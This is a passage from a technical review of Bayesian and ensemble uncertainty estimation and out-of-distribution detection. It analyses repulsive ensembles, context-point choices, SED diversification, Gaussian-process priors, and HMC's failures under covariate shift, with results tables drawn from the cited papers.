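If uncertainty identifies the cases a network is likely to get wrong, referral should improve the result on the remaining cases. It did for every method on the American scans. On the Indian scans, it made every method in the table worse except mean-field inference, which had been the weakest on the American ones. FSVI declined less than dropout or the ensemble, but its AUROC fell from 0.941 to 0.772. Referral changes the mix of diseased and healthier eyes, which can affect the AUROC, but mean-field inference also had higher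 accuracy, at 92.7% against 89.8% for FSVI. The paper's summary that only dropout outperformed FSVI in this task does not hold for the Indian scans at high referral rates, where the best single model used no context points.

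## Ensembles made to disagree on training data, altered images or other data

The networks of a deep ensemble train separately, without context points. A repulsive ensemble trains its networks together and pushes apart either their weights or their outputs at chosen inputs, much as the MOD method pushes networks apart on uniform noise. In experiments with photographs, OOD detection ranged from better than a deep ensemble's to worse than chance, depending only on which inputs were chosen.

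### Attraction and repulsion

D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, derived the push from Bayes' rule. In an ensemble of $n$ networks, the weights $w_i$ of each network change at every step by a small multiple of

$$\underbrace{\nabla_{w_i}\log p(w_i\mid\mathcal{D})}_{\text{attraction}}-\underbrace{\frac{\sum_{j}\nabla_{w_i}k(w_i,w_j)}{\sum_{j}k(w_i,w_j)}}_{\text{repulsion}}.$$

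The first term pulls each network toward weights that fit the data and the prior. Alone, it gives an ordinary deep ensemble. The kernel $k$ measures how similar two networks are, for example by $\exp(-\lVert w_i-w_j\rVert^2/h)$ with a bandwidth $h$. Its gradient points from $w_i$ toward $w_j$, so the minus sign pushes the two apart. This repulsion fades once they are far from each other.

For infinitely many networks whose weights have a density $\rho$, the KL divergence between $\rho$ and the posterior falls if every network follows $\nabla\log p(w\mid\mathcal{D})-\nabla\log\rho(w)$. The two terms cancel once $\rho$ equals the posterior. A real ensemble has no density, so D'Angelo and Fortuin estimate one by placing a kernel on each network. The repulsion term is the gradient of the logarithm of that estimate, which is why the fraction has this form. As the number of networks grows, the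 estimate becomes exact and the ensemble converges to the true posterior.

Real ensembles have between five and fifty members, far from that limit. In an example with two members that have a single weight each, a standard normal posterior and $h=1$, both members end at 0 without repulsion and at about ±0.52 with it. The repulsive ensemble's variance is then 0.27, compared with 1 for the posterior, and no other choice of $h$ raises the ensemble's variance above 0.28. A small repulsive ensemble can therefore still understate epistemic uncertainty.

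### Distance between weights and distance between outputs

Two networks can have very different weights and compute the same function. Swapping two hidden units, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the output, and a layer of 100 units can be ordered in about $10^{158}$ ways. In a ReLU network, multiplying a unit's incoming weights by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten also leaves the output the same. Repulsion between weights can therefore push networks apart in these ways without increasing the spread of their predictions.

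*Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (2026) puts several output layers on one shared network and penalises them for having similar weights. This raised their average diversity from 0.037 to 0.981, where 1 means the weight vectors are perpendicular. Yet the predictions of a deep ensemble of the same size still varied by orders of magnitude more on familiar images. Penalising similar predictions recovered much of the missing variance and improved the detection of house numbers without reducing accuracy.

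The alternative is to compare outputs. At a set of context points $X$, the kernel becomes

$$k(f_i,f_j)=\exp\!\big(-\lVert f_i(X)-f_j(X)\rVert^2/h\big).$$

Networks that compute the same function now count as identical, whatever their weights. But the repulsion now depends on the choice of $X$.

In the two-feature example, repulsion at the training inputs, like any other penalty there, puts no force on $w_2$. If training includes weight decay, which stands in for the prior, $w_2$ shrinks to 0 in every member and the ensemble ends up with method B's blind spot. Without weight decay, $w_2$ keeps its random starting value. (Repulsion between weights would work in this model, because every pair of weights gives a different function.)

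### Repulsion at or near the training inputs

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Function Space Particle Optimization for Bayesian Neural Networks*, moved this kind of inference from weights to functions. SimPEL later combined their method, functional Stein variational gradient descent, with a simulator. According to Steger and colleagues, the 2019 paper drew its context points from a smoothed estimate of the training distribution. The theory allows other distributions, but it guarantees convergence to the posterior only if the posterior is determined by how the function behaves at the points the chosen distribution can produce.

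D'Angelo and Fortuin pushed the outputs of ensemble members apart on batches of training inputs. In a one-dimensional test with two clusters of 45 training points each, these ensembles were uncertain in the gap between the clusters and came close to HMC, while deep ensembles and ensembles with repulsion between weights were overconfident there. A nonlinear network uses the same weights inside and outside the clusters, so pushing the outputs apart at the training points presumably also spread the predictions in the gap.

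The image results were mixed. The ensembles had 50 members on FashionMNIST and 20 on CIFAR-10, with MNIST digits and SVHN house numbers as the OOD sets. The table gives AUROC for two scores: the entropy of the averaged prediction and the disagreement between members.

| Method | FashionMNIST: accuracy | AUROC, entropy | AUROC, disagreement | CIFAR-10: accuracy | AUROC, entropy | AUROC, disagreement |
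|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 91.1% | 0.958 | 0.975 | 85.6% | 0.843 | 0.736 |
| Wang and colleagues' method | 89.9% | 0.956 | 0.975 | 84.5% | 0.783 | 0.712 |
| Repulsion between weights | 91.2% | 0.960 | 0.970 | 85.9% | 0.838 | 0.735 |
| Repulsion between outputs | 91.3% | 0.971 | 0.980 | 84.9% | 0.791 | 0.758 |

On clothing images, repulsion between outputs helped a little by every measure in the table. On CIFAR-10, it made disagreement a better detector but entropy a much worse one, and the plain ensemble's entropy was the best detector. The CIFAR-10 versions with repulsion between outputs were also less accurate than the deep ensemble, and those with repulsion between weights were slightly less diverse, although D'Angelo and Fortuin write that all their methods improve on deep ensembles in accuracy and diversity.

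### A direct comparison on digits

Steger and colleagues suspected that the training inputs caused such results, and compared several sets of context points. To reduce computation, they train one network, freeze it and replace its last layer with ten linear output layers, or heads, which repel one another. With 640 features and ten classes, the heads have 64,100 trainable parameters in total. In *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, Klein (2025) found that ensembles of this type made predictions fastest in a comparison on embedded hardware.

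Their first image test uses DirtyMNIST, which mixes ordinary MNIST digits with artificial ones that fit several classes. Both kinds are in the training data, so epistemic uncertainty should be low for both, and an ambiguous digit should have high aleatoric uncertainty only. The OOD images come from KMNIST, FashionMNIST and Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets. Steger and colleagues tried three sources of context points:

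- the training images themselves,
- eMNIST, a related set of handwritten characters,
- training images cut into patches and reassembled in random order, which destroys the shape of the digit but keeps the strokes.

The table gives the AUROC of epistemic uncertainty, averaged over ten runs, with the standard deviation between runs for the harder task. The numbers 16, 8 and 4 are the paper's shuffle settings.

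| Context points | Accuracy | Clean digits vs OOD | Ambiguous digits vs OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.5% | 0.994 | 0.962 ± 0.015 |
| Training images | 83.2% | 0.993 | 0.954 ± 0.028 |
| eMNIST | 83.5% | 0.993 | 0.995 ± 0.002 |
| Shuffled patches, 16 | 83.5% | 0.995 | 0.977 ± 0.014 |
| Shuffled patches, 8 | 83.5% | 0.994 | 0.986 ± 0.006 |
| Shuffled patches, 4 | 83.5% | 0.995 | 0.991 ± 0.004 |
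| Deep ensemble of five | 83.3% | 0.990 | 0.939 ± 0.016 |

Clean digits are so easy to tell from the OOD images that the context points hardly matter. On ambiguous digits, eMNIST context points close most of the gap to a perfect score. Their gain of 0.034 is about seven standard errors if the runs are independent. Shuffled patches also help and require no outside data.

Steger and colleagues conclude that repulsion at the training images is worse than no repulsion, but this table does not show that for detection. The drop of 0.008 is smaller than the spread of 0.028 between runs and less than one standard error of the difference. The evidence is stronger for accuracy, which fell by 0.3 percentage points, more than three standard errors. No other set of context points reduced accuracy.

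Repulsion between the heads' weights gave the same figures as no repulsion, to the last printed digit. The heads have no hidden units, so the usual explanation, that swapping hidden units changes the weights but not the function, does not apply. The repulsion term was more likely too weak to have an effect.

DDU was the best detector in this test, reaching 0.9996 without repulsion or an ensemble. It measures how densely the training images surround a new image in the network's feature space. It did worse with a network trained on CIFAR-100, where its AUROC on images from Tiny ImageNet was 0.541, against 0.825 for the heads without repulsion.

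In digit recognition, the auxiliary data arguably overlap with the test data, since eMNIST resembles two of the three OOD sets. Pictures of clothing also helped, although they don't resemble those two sets. With FashionMNIST as the source of context points and ResNet-18 as the frozen part, the AUROC for ambiguous digits against KMNIST rose from 0.933 to 0.990, and against eMNIST from 0.844 to 0.936. With two older VGG networks, using Omniglot as the source made detection of both eMNIST and clothing worse than with no repulsion.

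The frozen network also limits what repulsion can do. If the network gives an unfamiliar image the same features as a familiar one, each head produces the same output for both, so repulsion cannot make the heads disagree on only one of them. With the small LeNet network, even context points from eMNIST itself raised the AUROC on eMNIST only from 0.790 to 0.871. With ResNet-18, the AUROC reached 0.981.

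### Photographs

The harm from using training images is clear on photographs. Steger and colleagues repeated the comparison with a larger network trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The out-of-distribution (OOD) sets in this table are Places365 (pictures of scenes) and a collection of textures.

| Context points | CIFAR-10: ECE | AUROC, scenes | AUROC, textures | CIFAR-100: ECE | AUROC, scenes | AUROC, textures |
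|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.010 | 0.911 | 0.899 | 0.036 | 0.788 | 0.856 |
| Training images | 0.057 | 0.447 | 0.420 | 0.064 | 0.577 | 0.515 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.016 | 0.916 | 0.942 | 0.041 | 0.824 | 0.904 |
| Shuffled patches, 16 | 0.006 | 0.859 | 0.874 | 0.037 | 0.813 | 0.902 |
| Deep ensemble of five | 0.008 | 0.909 | 0.942 | 0.017 | 0.777 | 0.839 |

With repulsion at the training images, the CIFAR-10 heads disagreed more about familiar photographs than about unfamiliar ones, so the AUROC fell below 0.5. The penalty had rewarded disagreement on the familiar images. The spread between runs was large (0.09 for scenes and 0.11 for textures), but far too small to explain a fall of more than 0.4. On digits, repulsion at the training images had left detection almost unchanged, possibly because the repulsion was weaker there relative to the fit.

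Shuffled patches are a poorer substitute for real images than the results on digits suggested. Steger and colleagues write in their summary that label-destroying augmentation achieves similar quality when no OOD data are available. That is roughly right for the CIFAR-100 network. For the CIFAR-10 network, however, the patches in the table improved calibration compared with no repulsion but lowered the AUROC on five of six OOD sets, including from 0.926 to 0.779 on house numbers. A shuffled photograph keeps the colours and textures of its class, so the heads may have learned to disagree about features that familiar images also have.

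The appendix contains the kind of test needed to address the overlap objection. In the next table, each row is a set of context points for the CIFAR-10 network and each column is an OOD set.

| Context points | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Scenes | Textures | House numbers | Noise images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.897 | 0.896 | 0.910 | 0.899 | 0.924 | 0.978 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.919 | 0.915 | 0.915 | 0.941 | 0.963 | 0.985 |
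| Tiny ImageNet | 0.895 | 0.904 | 0.916 | 0.942 | 0.943 | 0.996 |
| Textures | 0.894 | 0.898 | 0.894 | 0.957 | 0.956 | 0.985 |
| House numbers | 0.868 | 0.851 | 0.833 | 0.888 | 0.991 | 0.931 |
| Noise images | 0.857 | 0.863 | 0.857 | 0.905 | 0.891 | 1.000 |

Context points from CIFAR-100, a set of varied photographs, improve detection in every column, including textures and house numbers, which look nothing like them. Using house numbers improves detection of house numbers but worsens detection of all the other data sets. Noise images give perfect detection of noise but lower the AUROC on four of the five real data sets. Textures also help with house numbers and noise images, but they lower the AUROC on scenes and hardly change it on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. These are averages over five runs, so differences of a few thousandths mean little.

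*Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) uses a milder kind of noise. It applies the repulsion at training inputs with noise added and relies on the disagreement spreading outward from there, as in the boundary hypothesis.

Steger and colleagues also measured NLL and ECE on corrupted versions of both test sets, using 19 kinds of corruption at five intensities. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, heads trained with repulsion were better calibrated than heads trained without it, and nearly as well calibrated as a deep ensemble. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, repulsion helped little. The researchers suggest that corruption can activate features unrelated to the class, and that disagreement at suitable context points makes the heads rely less on those features. They do not break these results down by context points, so it is unclear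 whether the inputs that are best for detecting unfamiliar images are also best for calibration under corruption.

### The price of disagreeing about a labelled image

At an unlabelled point, disagreement costs nothing in fit. At a labelled point it does. For a numerical outcome $y$ and members $f_1,\dots,f_M$ with average $\bar f$,

$$\frac1M\sum_m(f_m-y)^2=(\bar f-y)^2+\frac1M\sum_m(f_m-\bar f)^2.$$

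If the average prediction does not change, added disagreement increases the members' own errors by the same amount. The average need not become less accurate, because predictions that are too high can offset others that are too low.

Ensemble members have less room to disagree in classification. If five members predict five different classes for a labelled image, at most one of them can be right. Milder disagreement lowers the ensemble's confidence before it changes the predicted class. Suppose ten heads each give the correct class a probability of 0.99, and repulsion pushes two of them down to 0.5. The average falls to 0.89. The ensemble still picks the correct class, so accuracy does not change, but it is less confident than it should be. This fits the CIFAR-100 results, where repulsion at the training images left accuracy at 80.6% and raised the ECE from 0.036 to 0.064.

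Some disagreement at training inputs is correct, because an exact posterior also has some spread there (0.091 in the two-feature example). Correctly weighted repulsion would only restore this spread. The log-likelihood grows with the number of training points $N$, while the repulsion is a single term. *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025), which applies repulsive ensembles to calculations in particle physics, therefore divides the repulsion by $N$ when it averages the log-likelihood over data points. With 50,000 training images, the repulsion would be 50,000 times too strong without that division.

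### Disagreement on hard training images

Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, deliberately sought disagreement on labelled images, because they considered it unclear how to define or find suitable OOD data for something as broad as ImageNet. They started from an earlier method, Agree to Disagree (A2D), which uses a separate unlabelled set. For two members that give probabilities $p$ and $p'$ to the class that the first one predicts, its penalty is

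$$-\log\big(p(1-p')+p'(1-p)\big).$$

The penalty is 3.9 if both probabilities are 0.99, and 0.02 if one is 0.99 and the other 0.01.

Their own method, SED, applies this penalty to the training images and weights each image by

$$\alpha_n=\frac{\ell_n}{\bar\ell^{\,2}},$$

where $\ell_n$ is the ensemble's loss on the image and $\bar\ell$ the average loss in the batch. Hard images thus get more weight than easy ones. The average weight in a batch is $1/\bar\ell$, so the pressure to disagree is low early in training, when most errors only show that the ensemble has not learned much yet.

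They trained the last two layers of five networks on ImageNet. They used the usual confidence of the averaged prediction and introduced the predictive diversity score (PDS), which is the sum over classes of the highest probability any member gives to that class. If every member is certain of its answer, the PDS is the number of different answers. For each kind of shift they report the ensemble that detected it best, so accuracy can differ between the two halves of this table.

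| Ensemble and score | Accuracy | AUROC, mild corruption | AUROC, strong corruption | Accuracy | AUROC, iNaturalist | AUROC, OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied training settings, confidence | 85.5% | 0.642 | 0.861 | 85.5% | 0.969 | 0.923 |
| A2D with a separate set, PDS | 85.2% | 0.599 | 0.850 | 85.2% | 0.971 | 0.939 |
| SED, confidence | 85.1% | 0.641 | 0.845 | 77.5% | 0.960 | 0.915 |
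| SED, PDS | 1.0% | 0.681 | 0.894 | 82.9% | 0.977 | 0.941 |

SED with PDS detects every kind of shift best, but the price is as expected. The ensemble that is best at detecting corruption gives five different answers from five members on ordinary ImageNet photographs, and it classifies 1.0% of them correctly. Nobody could use it as a classifier. On iNaturalist and OpenImages, whose images belong to classes that ImageNet does not have, the loss is 2.6 percentage points compared with the ensemble in the first row. A2D achieves nearly the same detection there with a separate data set and loses only 0.3 points. (The appendix lists SED's best AUROCs beside an accuracy of 85.3%. Those rows apparently combine different ensembles.)

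The separate set did not need to be well chosen in this case, since A2D performed almost identically with either of two collections of unusual ImageNet pictures. However, it produced little disagreement among the ensemble's members with either collection.

The choice of score accounts for much of the apparent contradiction between SED's detection results and those of Steger and colleagues, whose heads became useless as detectors after repulsion at the training images. When Rubinstein and colleagues measured SED's epistemic uncertainty by mutual information, as Steger and colleagues did, the AUROC was between 0.503 and 0.586 on all four OOD sets. PDS did much better, which is odd. For two members, PDS is one plus the total variation distance between their predictions, so it also measures disagreement and ought to behave more like mutual information.

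Forced disagreement did improve accuracy on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, cartoons and other renditions. An ensemble of 50 networks made to disagree was about 54% accurate on it, compared with 48.5% for 50 networks with varied training settings. On ordinary photographs, the ensemble made to disagree was 83.7% accurate. Its members may not all rely on the same features, which helps when some of those features are missing.

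### Physics, where the domain is known

Physicists often know the range of inputs in advance, and an equation may determine much of the function between measurements. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* lists uses of repulsive ensembles to approximate particle-collision amplitudes, calibrate energy measurements and infer cosmological parameters.

*Repulsive Ensembles for Bayesian Inference in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Pilar, Heinonen and Wahlström, 2025) applies the repulsion at the measured data points, the choice that did so badly on photographs. A physics-informed network learns a function from noisy measurements and is penalised wherever it violates a differential equation. That penalty applies at unlabelled points across the whole domain, so the method already has another kind of context point. Each member also learns the equation's unknown parameters, and the repulsion acts on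 both those parameters and the outputs.

A test on exponential growth, $df/dt=\lambda f$, compared 50 trained networks with a Monte Carlo sample of the posterior. Without repulsion, the networks nearly collapsed to a single curve, and the average log-likelihood per test point was −60,564.5. The best repulsive version raised it to −4.1, while the error of the mean prediction hardly changed (0.61 against 0.62). The distance from the Monte Carlo posterior fell from 2.5 to 0.8. For a damped oscillator with a gap in the measurements, the log-likelihood rose from −1,498.9 to −2.0, again with almost the same error. The ensemble's predictions in the gap still varied as possible oscillations, because each network individually satisfied the equation.

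So disagreement at labelled points did not reduce accuracy here. The measurements were few and noisy, so different curves could fit them, and the derivation weights the repulsion by the noise variance divided by the number of measurements. The average of a regression ensemble can also stay accurate while its members' predictions spread out.

Most of the improvement in the growth problem came from repulsion between values of the parameter $\lambda$, which alone reduced the distance from the Monte Carlo posterior from 2.5 to 0.9. Repulsion between outputs alone reduced it only to 2.1. Repulsion between parameter values works here because different growth rates always produce different curves, whereas different network weights can produce the same curve. Pilar and colleagues tested only simple equations with few dimensions and do not know how the method would perform on harder ones.

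## What exact Bayesian inference says far from the data

Far from the data, an exact Bayesian posterior can be very uncertain or almost certain, depending on the prior. But most OOD tests reward high uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs, and auxiliary data sets and repulsion between networks are ways of producing it. The main objection to judging approximate inference by these tests is that, if the posterior mostly matches the prior on those inputs, the score measures how well the prior suits the test rather than how well the method approximates the posterior.

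### One training point and two kernels

Gaussian processes are a good place to check the objection, because their posterior has an exact formula. For training inputs $X$ with kernel matrix $K$ and noise variance $\sigma^2$, the epistemic variance at a new input $x$ is

$$v(x)=k(x,x)-k(x,X)\,\big[K+\sigma^2I\big]^{-1}k(X,x).$$

The first term is the prior variance, and the second is the reduction due to the data. Rasmussen and Williams (2006) derive this result in the *Regression* chapter of *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*. The formula does not include the training outcomes, so with a fixed kernel and noise variance, the model is just as certain when it fits the data badly as when it fits them well.

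With a single training input $x_1$, the formula becomes

$$v(x)=k(x,x)-\frac{k(x,x_1)^2}{k(x_1,x_1)+\sigma^2}.$$

Let $x_1=1$ and $\sigma^2=0.1$. The squared-exponential (RBF) kernel is $k(x,x')=e^{-(x-x')^2/2}$ and gives $v(x)=1-e^{-(x-1)^2}/1.1$. The linear kernel $k(x,x')=xx'$ describes a line through the origin with an $N(0,1)$ slope and gives $v(x)=x^2/11$.

| Input | Squared-exponential: prior variance | Posterior variance | Linear: prior variance | Posterior variance |
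|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.666 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.091 | 1 | 0.091 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.666 | 4 | 0.364 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.983 | 9 | 0.818 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.000 | 16 | 1.455 |

The observation has almost no effect three units away under the squared-exponential kernel, but under the linear kernel it removes ten elevenths of the prior variance at every distance. The two models' predictions match at the training input and differ sharply at 0, where the linear model has zero variance. Both posteriors are exact, so none of these differences come from approximation error.

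The variance also splits into two parts:

$$v(x)=\mathrm{Var}\big[f(x)\mid f(X)\big]+\mathrm{Var}_{p(f(X)\mid\mathcal D)}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)\mid f(X)\big]\Big).$$

The first part depends only on the prior and would remain even if we knew the function's true values at the training inputs. The second part is the remaining uncertainty about those values, which the prior's covariances carry over to $x$. For the squared-exponential kernel, the first part accounts for 0.982 of the 0.983 at $x=3$. For the linear kernel, the first part is zero everywhere. So the posterior repeats the prior far from the data only for some kernels, but for every kernel the prior determines how far an observation's influence extends.

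### Infinitely wide networks

It is hard to tell which prior over functions a prior over weights implies. But an infinitely wide network with suitably scaled random weights is a Gaussian process whose kernel depends on the activation function. Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021) used this limit to study, without approximation error, the question in their title, *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*

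For one hidden layer of ReLUs and $d$ input features, the kernel is

$$k(x,x')=\sigma_b^2+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{2\pi}\sqrt{k_0(x,x)\,k_0(x',x')}\,\big(\sin\theta+(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta\big),$$

where $k_0(x,x')=\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2\,x^\top x'/d$, the angle $\theta$ satisfies $\cos\theta=k_0(x,x')/\sqrt{k_0(x,x)\,k_0(x',x')}$, and $\sigma_b^2$ and $\sigma_w^2$ set the variances of the biases and weights. Deeper networks apply the same step repeatedly. Henning and colleagues also examined networks with tanh and error-function activations, as well as three traditional kernels: RBF, periodic and dot-product.

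The tests were regressions with two-dimensional inputs. One had 20 training points in two Gaussian clusters, and the other had 50 points in two concentric rings, the inner one between radii 3 and 4 and the outer one between 8 and 9. The RBF kernel gave low uncertainty near the training points and high uncertainty elsewhere. The uncertainty of the infinitely wide two-layer ReLU network followed the data less closely, and on the rings it could not be used to detect outliers in the centre or between the rings. The periodic and dot-product kernels were also unsuitable for outlier detection.

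HMC on ReLU networks of width 5 and 100 produced patterns similar to those of the infinite network, so poor approximation cannot be the whole explanation. As Henning and colleagues point out, the prior variance under the ReLU kernel depends on the input. At their settings ($\sigma_b=\sigma_w=1$, $d=2$), the formula above gives a one-layer network a prior variance of $1.5+\lVert x\rVert^2/4$. This is 1.5 at the centre of the rings and 19.6 at a radius of 8.5, in the middle of the outer ring, so even before training, the model's uncertainty is far lower at the empty centre than where most of the data will be.

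They explain the success of the RBF kernel by rewriting the variance as

$$v(x)=k(x,x)-\sum_i\beta_i(x)\,k(x,x_i).$$

The first term is constant for this kernel, and the sum loosely resembles a density estimate that places a small Gaussian on each training point, so the variance is low where the data are dense. Unlike the weights in such an estimate, the coefficients $\beta_i$ can be negative, although Henning and colleagues write that they never are. With noise-free training points at 1 and 2, for example, the second coefficient at $x=0$ is about −0.37. The variance also responds much more to distance than to density. With Henning and colleagues' noise variance of 0.02, the variance one unit from a single training point is 0.639, and a hundred points at the same place lower it only to 0.632.

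The same paper gives a thought experiment that does not depend on a kernel. Suppose a model allows only two functions, which differ at every input. Once the data have ruled one out, the model has no epistemic uncertainty at any input, however unusual. Henning and colleagues conclude that Bayesian inference has no intrinsic link to OOD detection. Their experiments covered only low-dimensional problems, and they ask others for evidence that would justify the widespread use of Bayesian neural networks for OOD detection.

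### When a better prior detects less

*On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) extended this work and proposed cosine or radial-basis activations as a partial remedy. Networks with these activations have kernels close to the RBF kernel, and in two dimensions their uncertainty behaves much as it would under that kernel, even at finite width.

But high uncertainty away from the data can conflict with good prediction. D'Angelo and Henning fitted data known to be periodic, once with an RBF kernel and once with a periodic kernel. The periodic kernel had the lower mean squared test error (0.014 against 0.029, with considerable spread) and the higher log marginal likelihood (−23.5 against −27.6). Its uncertainty was also low outside the range of the data, because it continued the pattern there. The RBF kernel would therefore score better on an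 OOD test, although the periodic kernel encodes correct knowledge and predicts better.

On images, they used an infinitely wide ReLU network to distinguish pairs of MNIST digits. The most uncertain test digit had much higher uncertainty than the least uncertain picture of clothing, but this is weak evidence because any imperfect detector will produce such a pair. Stronger evidence is that some of the lowest uncertainties belonged to inputs from outside the training distribution.

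D'Angelo and Henning object that papers often introduce a new approximation to the posterior by testing it on an OOD benchmark, which suggests that the true posterior would do well on that benchmark. Their examples include D'Angelo's own paper on repulsive ensembles. They also compare choosing context points for a prior over functions to training on OOD data.

### Close approximations that fail on corrupted images

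The objection matters more because approximating the posterior more closely can make predictions under shift much worse, as Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) found in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*. They started from an earlier experiment in which HMC, applied to a ResNet-20 network, was over 5 percentage points more accurate than MAP training on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. On the most heavily pixelated images, HMC's accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for MAP.

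They then ran HMC on smaller networks and compared it with MAP training and an ensemble of ten MAP networks. HMC versions of a convolutional network trained on MNIST were nearly 20 percentage points less accurate than MAP on house numbers. On digits with altered brightness or added fog, one HMC version did no better than guessing, while the ensemble stayed above 90% accuracy. HMC was most competitive on rotated, shifted, sheared and rescaled digits. These results are a clear exception to the close relation that Abe and colleagues found between performance on in-distribution and shifted data.

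The explanation involves features that never vary in training, such as the corner pixels of MNIST images, which are always black. A first-layer weight attached to one of these pixels is always multiplied by zero, so it cannot affect the fit. If its prior is independent of the other weights, its posterior equals its prior. HMC therefore gives the weight a different random value in each sample, whereas MAP training sets it to zero, where the prior density is highest. When noise makes the corner pixel bright, the random weights start to affect the prediction. The second weight in the two-feature example could not affect the fit either. Method A left it at its prior, while method B, like MAP training, set it to zero.

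In a nonlinear network, the random weights do more than widen the prediction. Suppose the other pixels contribute 1 to the input of a ReLU, and the weight $w$ on the corner pixel has an $N(0,1)$ posterior. When the pixel is 0, the unit's output is 1. When it is 3, the average output is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,1+3w)\big]\approx1.76,$$

while the MAP unit still outputs 1. Without the ReLU, the average would also stay at 1, because positive and negative weights would cancel out. This is why Izmailov and colleagues exempt models that are linear in their parameters. The average prediction of such a model coincides with the MAP prediction, although its variance still grows.

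Their general result covers any linear combination of pixels that is constant in the training data, and for convolutional networks any such combination within small image patches. They tested it by adding noise to MNIST images along 50 directions in which the training images hardly vary. This damaged the HMC predictions but not the MAP predictions. Noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation affected both about equally. Small training sets leave more directions undetermined, which may be why HMC was also less accurate than MAP with only 50 training digits (53.4% against 66.4%). With 1,000 digits, the two were equally accurate.

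MAP training ignores features that were constant in the training data. This works well here because noise in the corners has no bearing on the digit, but it would be a mistake if such a feature did matter. Deep ensembles average several MAP solutions, so they share this robustness, which probably contributed to their success on the corrupted images of Ovadia and colleagues. To the extent that it did, they succeeded by departing from the exact posterior.

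HMC did better on uncertainty than on accuracy. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, its log-likelihood and ECE were better than MAP's on average, but much worse than the ensemble's under strong corruption. Izmailov and colleagues argue that a good representation of uncertainty should not leave a model unable to identify an image that is still clearly recognisable.

They also changed the prior while continuing to use HMC. Their EmpCov prior gives the first-layer weights the distribution

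$$w^{1}\sim\mathcal N\big(0,\;\alpha\Sigma+\epsilon I\big),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, $\alpha$ sets the scale and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. In a direction where the inputs do not vary, the prior variance is only $\epsilon$, so the weights stay close to zero. With this prior, HMC became competitive with deep ensembles on many of the shifts, particularly noise. This is good evidence for the objection, because the score under shift improved greatly without any improvement in the inference method.

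EmpCov achieves this by making the network nearly ignore unfamiliar directions, which also removes most of the epistemic uncertainty that variation along them could cause. EmpCov did not help when the training images contained ten extra pixels that revealed the class and were absent from the test images. In that test, a fully connected network's log-likelihood was lower with EmpCov (−1.146) than with an ordinary Gaussian prior (−0.598).

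### A prior that depends on the new input

Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, accept that the prior matters far from the data and try to make it respond to the input. In a standard Bayesian model, the arrival of a new input $x^*$ without its outcome leaves the distribution of the parameters $\theta$ unchanged. Their method, VIDS, replaces the prior $p(\theta)$ with $p(\theta\mid x_{1:N},x^*)$, so that the prediction becomes

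$$p(y^*\mid x^*,\mathcal D)=\int p(y^*\mid x^*,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid x^*,\mathcal D)\,d\theta.$$

Slavutsky and Blei motivate this with a logistic regression in which one of two features is constant during training, so the data cannot separate that feature's coefficient from the intercept. The distinction matters when a new input has a different value for that feature, and they want the prior to account for this.

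For two classes, their prior is

$$p(\theta\mid x_{1:N},x^*)\;\propto\prod_{x\in\{x_1,\dots,x_N,x^*\}}p(0\mid x,\theta)\,p(1\mid x,\theta).$$

Each input contributes as if someone had observed it once with each label. Kristiadi and colleagues' outlier exposure likelihood works the same way, but uses auxiliary images instead of the new input. The factor for $x^*$ is 0.25 if $\theta$ gives each class 50%, and 0.0099 if it gives one class 99%, so the prior favours parameters that give the classes similar probabilities at $x^*$.

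Suppose that without this factor, a setting that gives the first class 99% has 90% of the probability, and one that gives it 50% has the other 10%. Adding the factor lowers the averaged prediction from 94% to 63%. But the factor can also reduce disagreement between settings. If three equally plausible settings give the first class 99%, 50% and 1%, the factor moves most of the probability to the 50% setting. The averaged prediction stays at 50%, but the mutual information falls from 0.61 to 0.07 bits. VIDS can therefore make a prediction less confident while reducing its epistemic uncertainty as usually measured.

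An inference network computes the approximate posterior for each $x^*$. Training it requires examples of shifted data, which Slavutsky and Blei create from the training set:

1. Draw a training sample and a small test sample at random, with replacement. Small samples often differ from the full data set by chance, and these differences serve as artificial shifts.
2. Repeat this to obtain several "environments".
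3. Train the inference network on the total objective over all environments, with an extra term that involves the variance of the objective between them.

They prove that, once the inputs are sorted into bins, at least one of enough resamples of a suitable size will probably come arbitrarily close to the future input distribution. The proof assumes that every bin with future inputs also contains training inputs. The motivating example violates this assumption because a feature that is constant in the training data has the same value in every resample. An appendix extends the result to future inputs in bins without training inputs, but only if the training and future input distributions are already close.

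The number of samples required can also be very large. In the image experiments, one group made up 10% of the training set and 90% of the test set. The probability that a random sample of 20 training images contains at least 18 from that group is about $1.6\times10^{-16}$, and the probability that it contains at least 10 is about seven in a million. Slavutsky and Blei used ten environments with test samples of 20 images, and trained for at most 50 steps. Training almost certainly never included an environment like the test set, so the theorem does not explain their image results.

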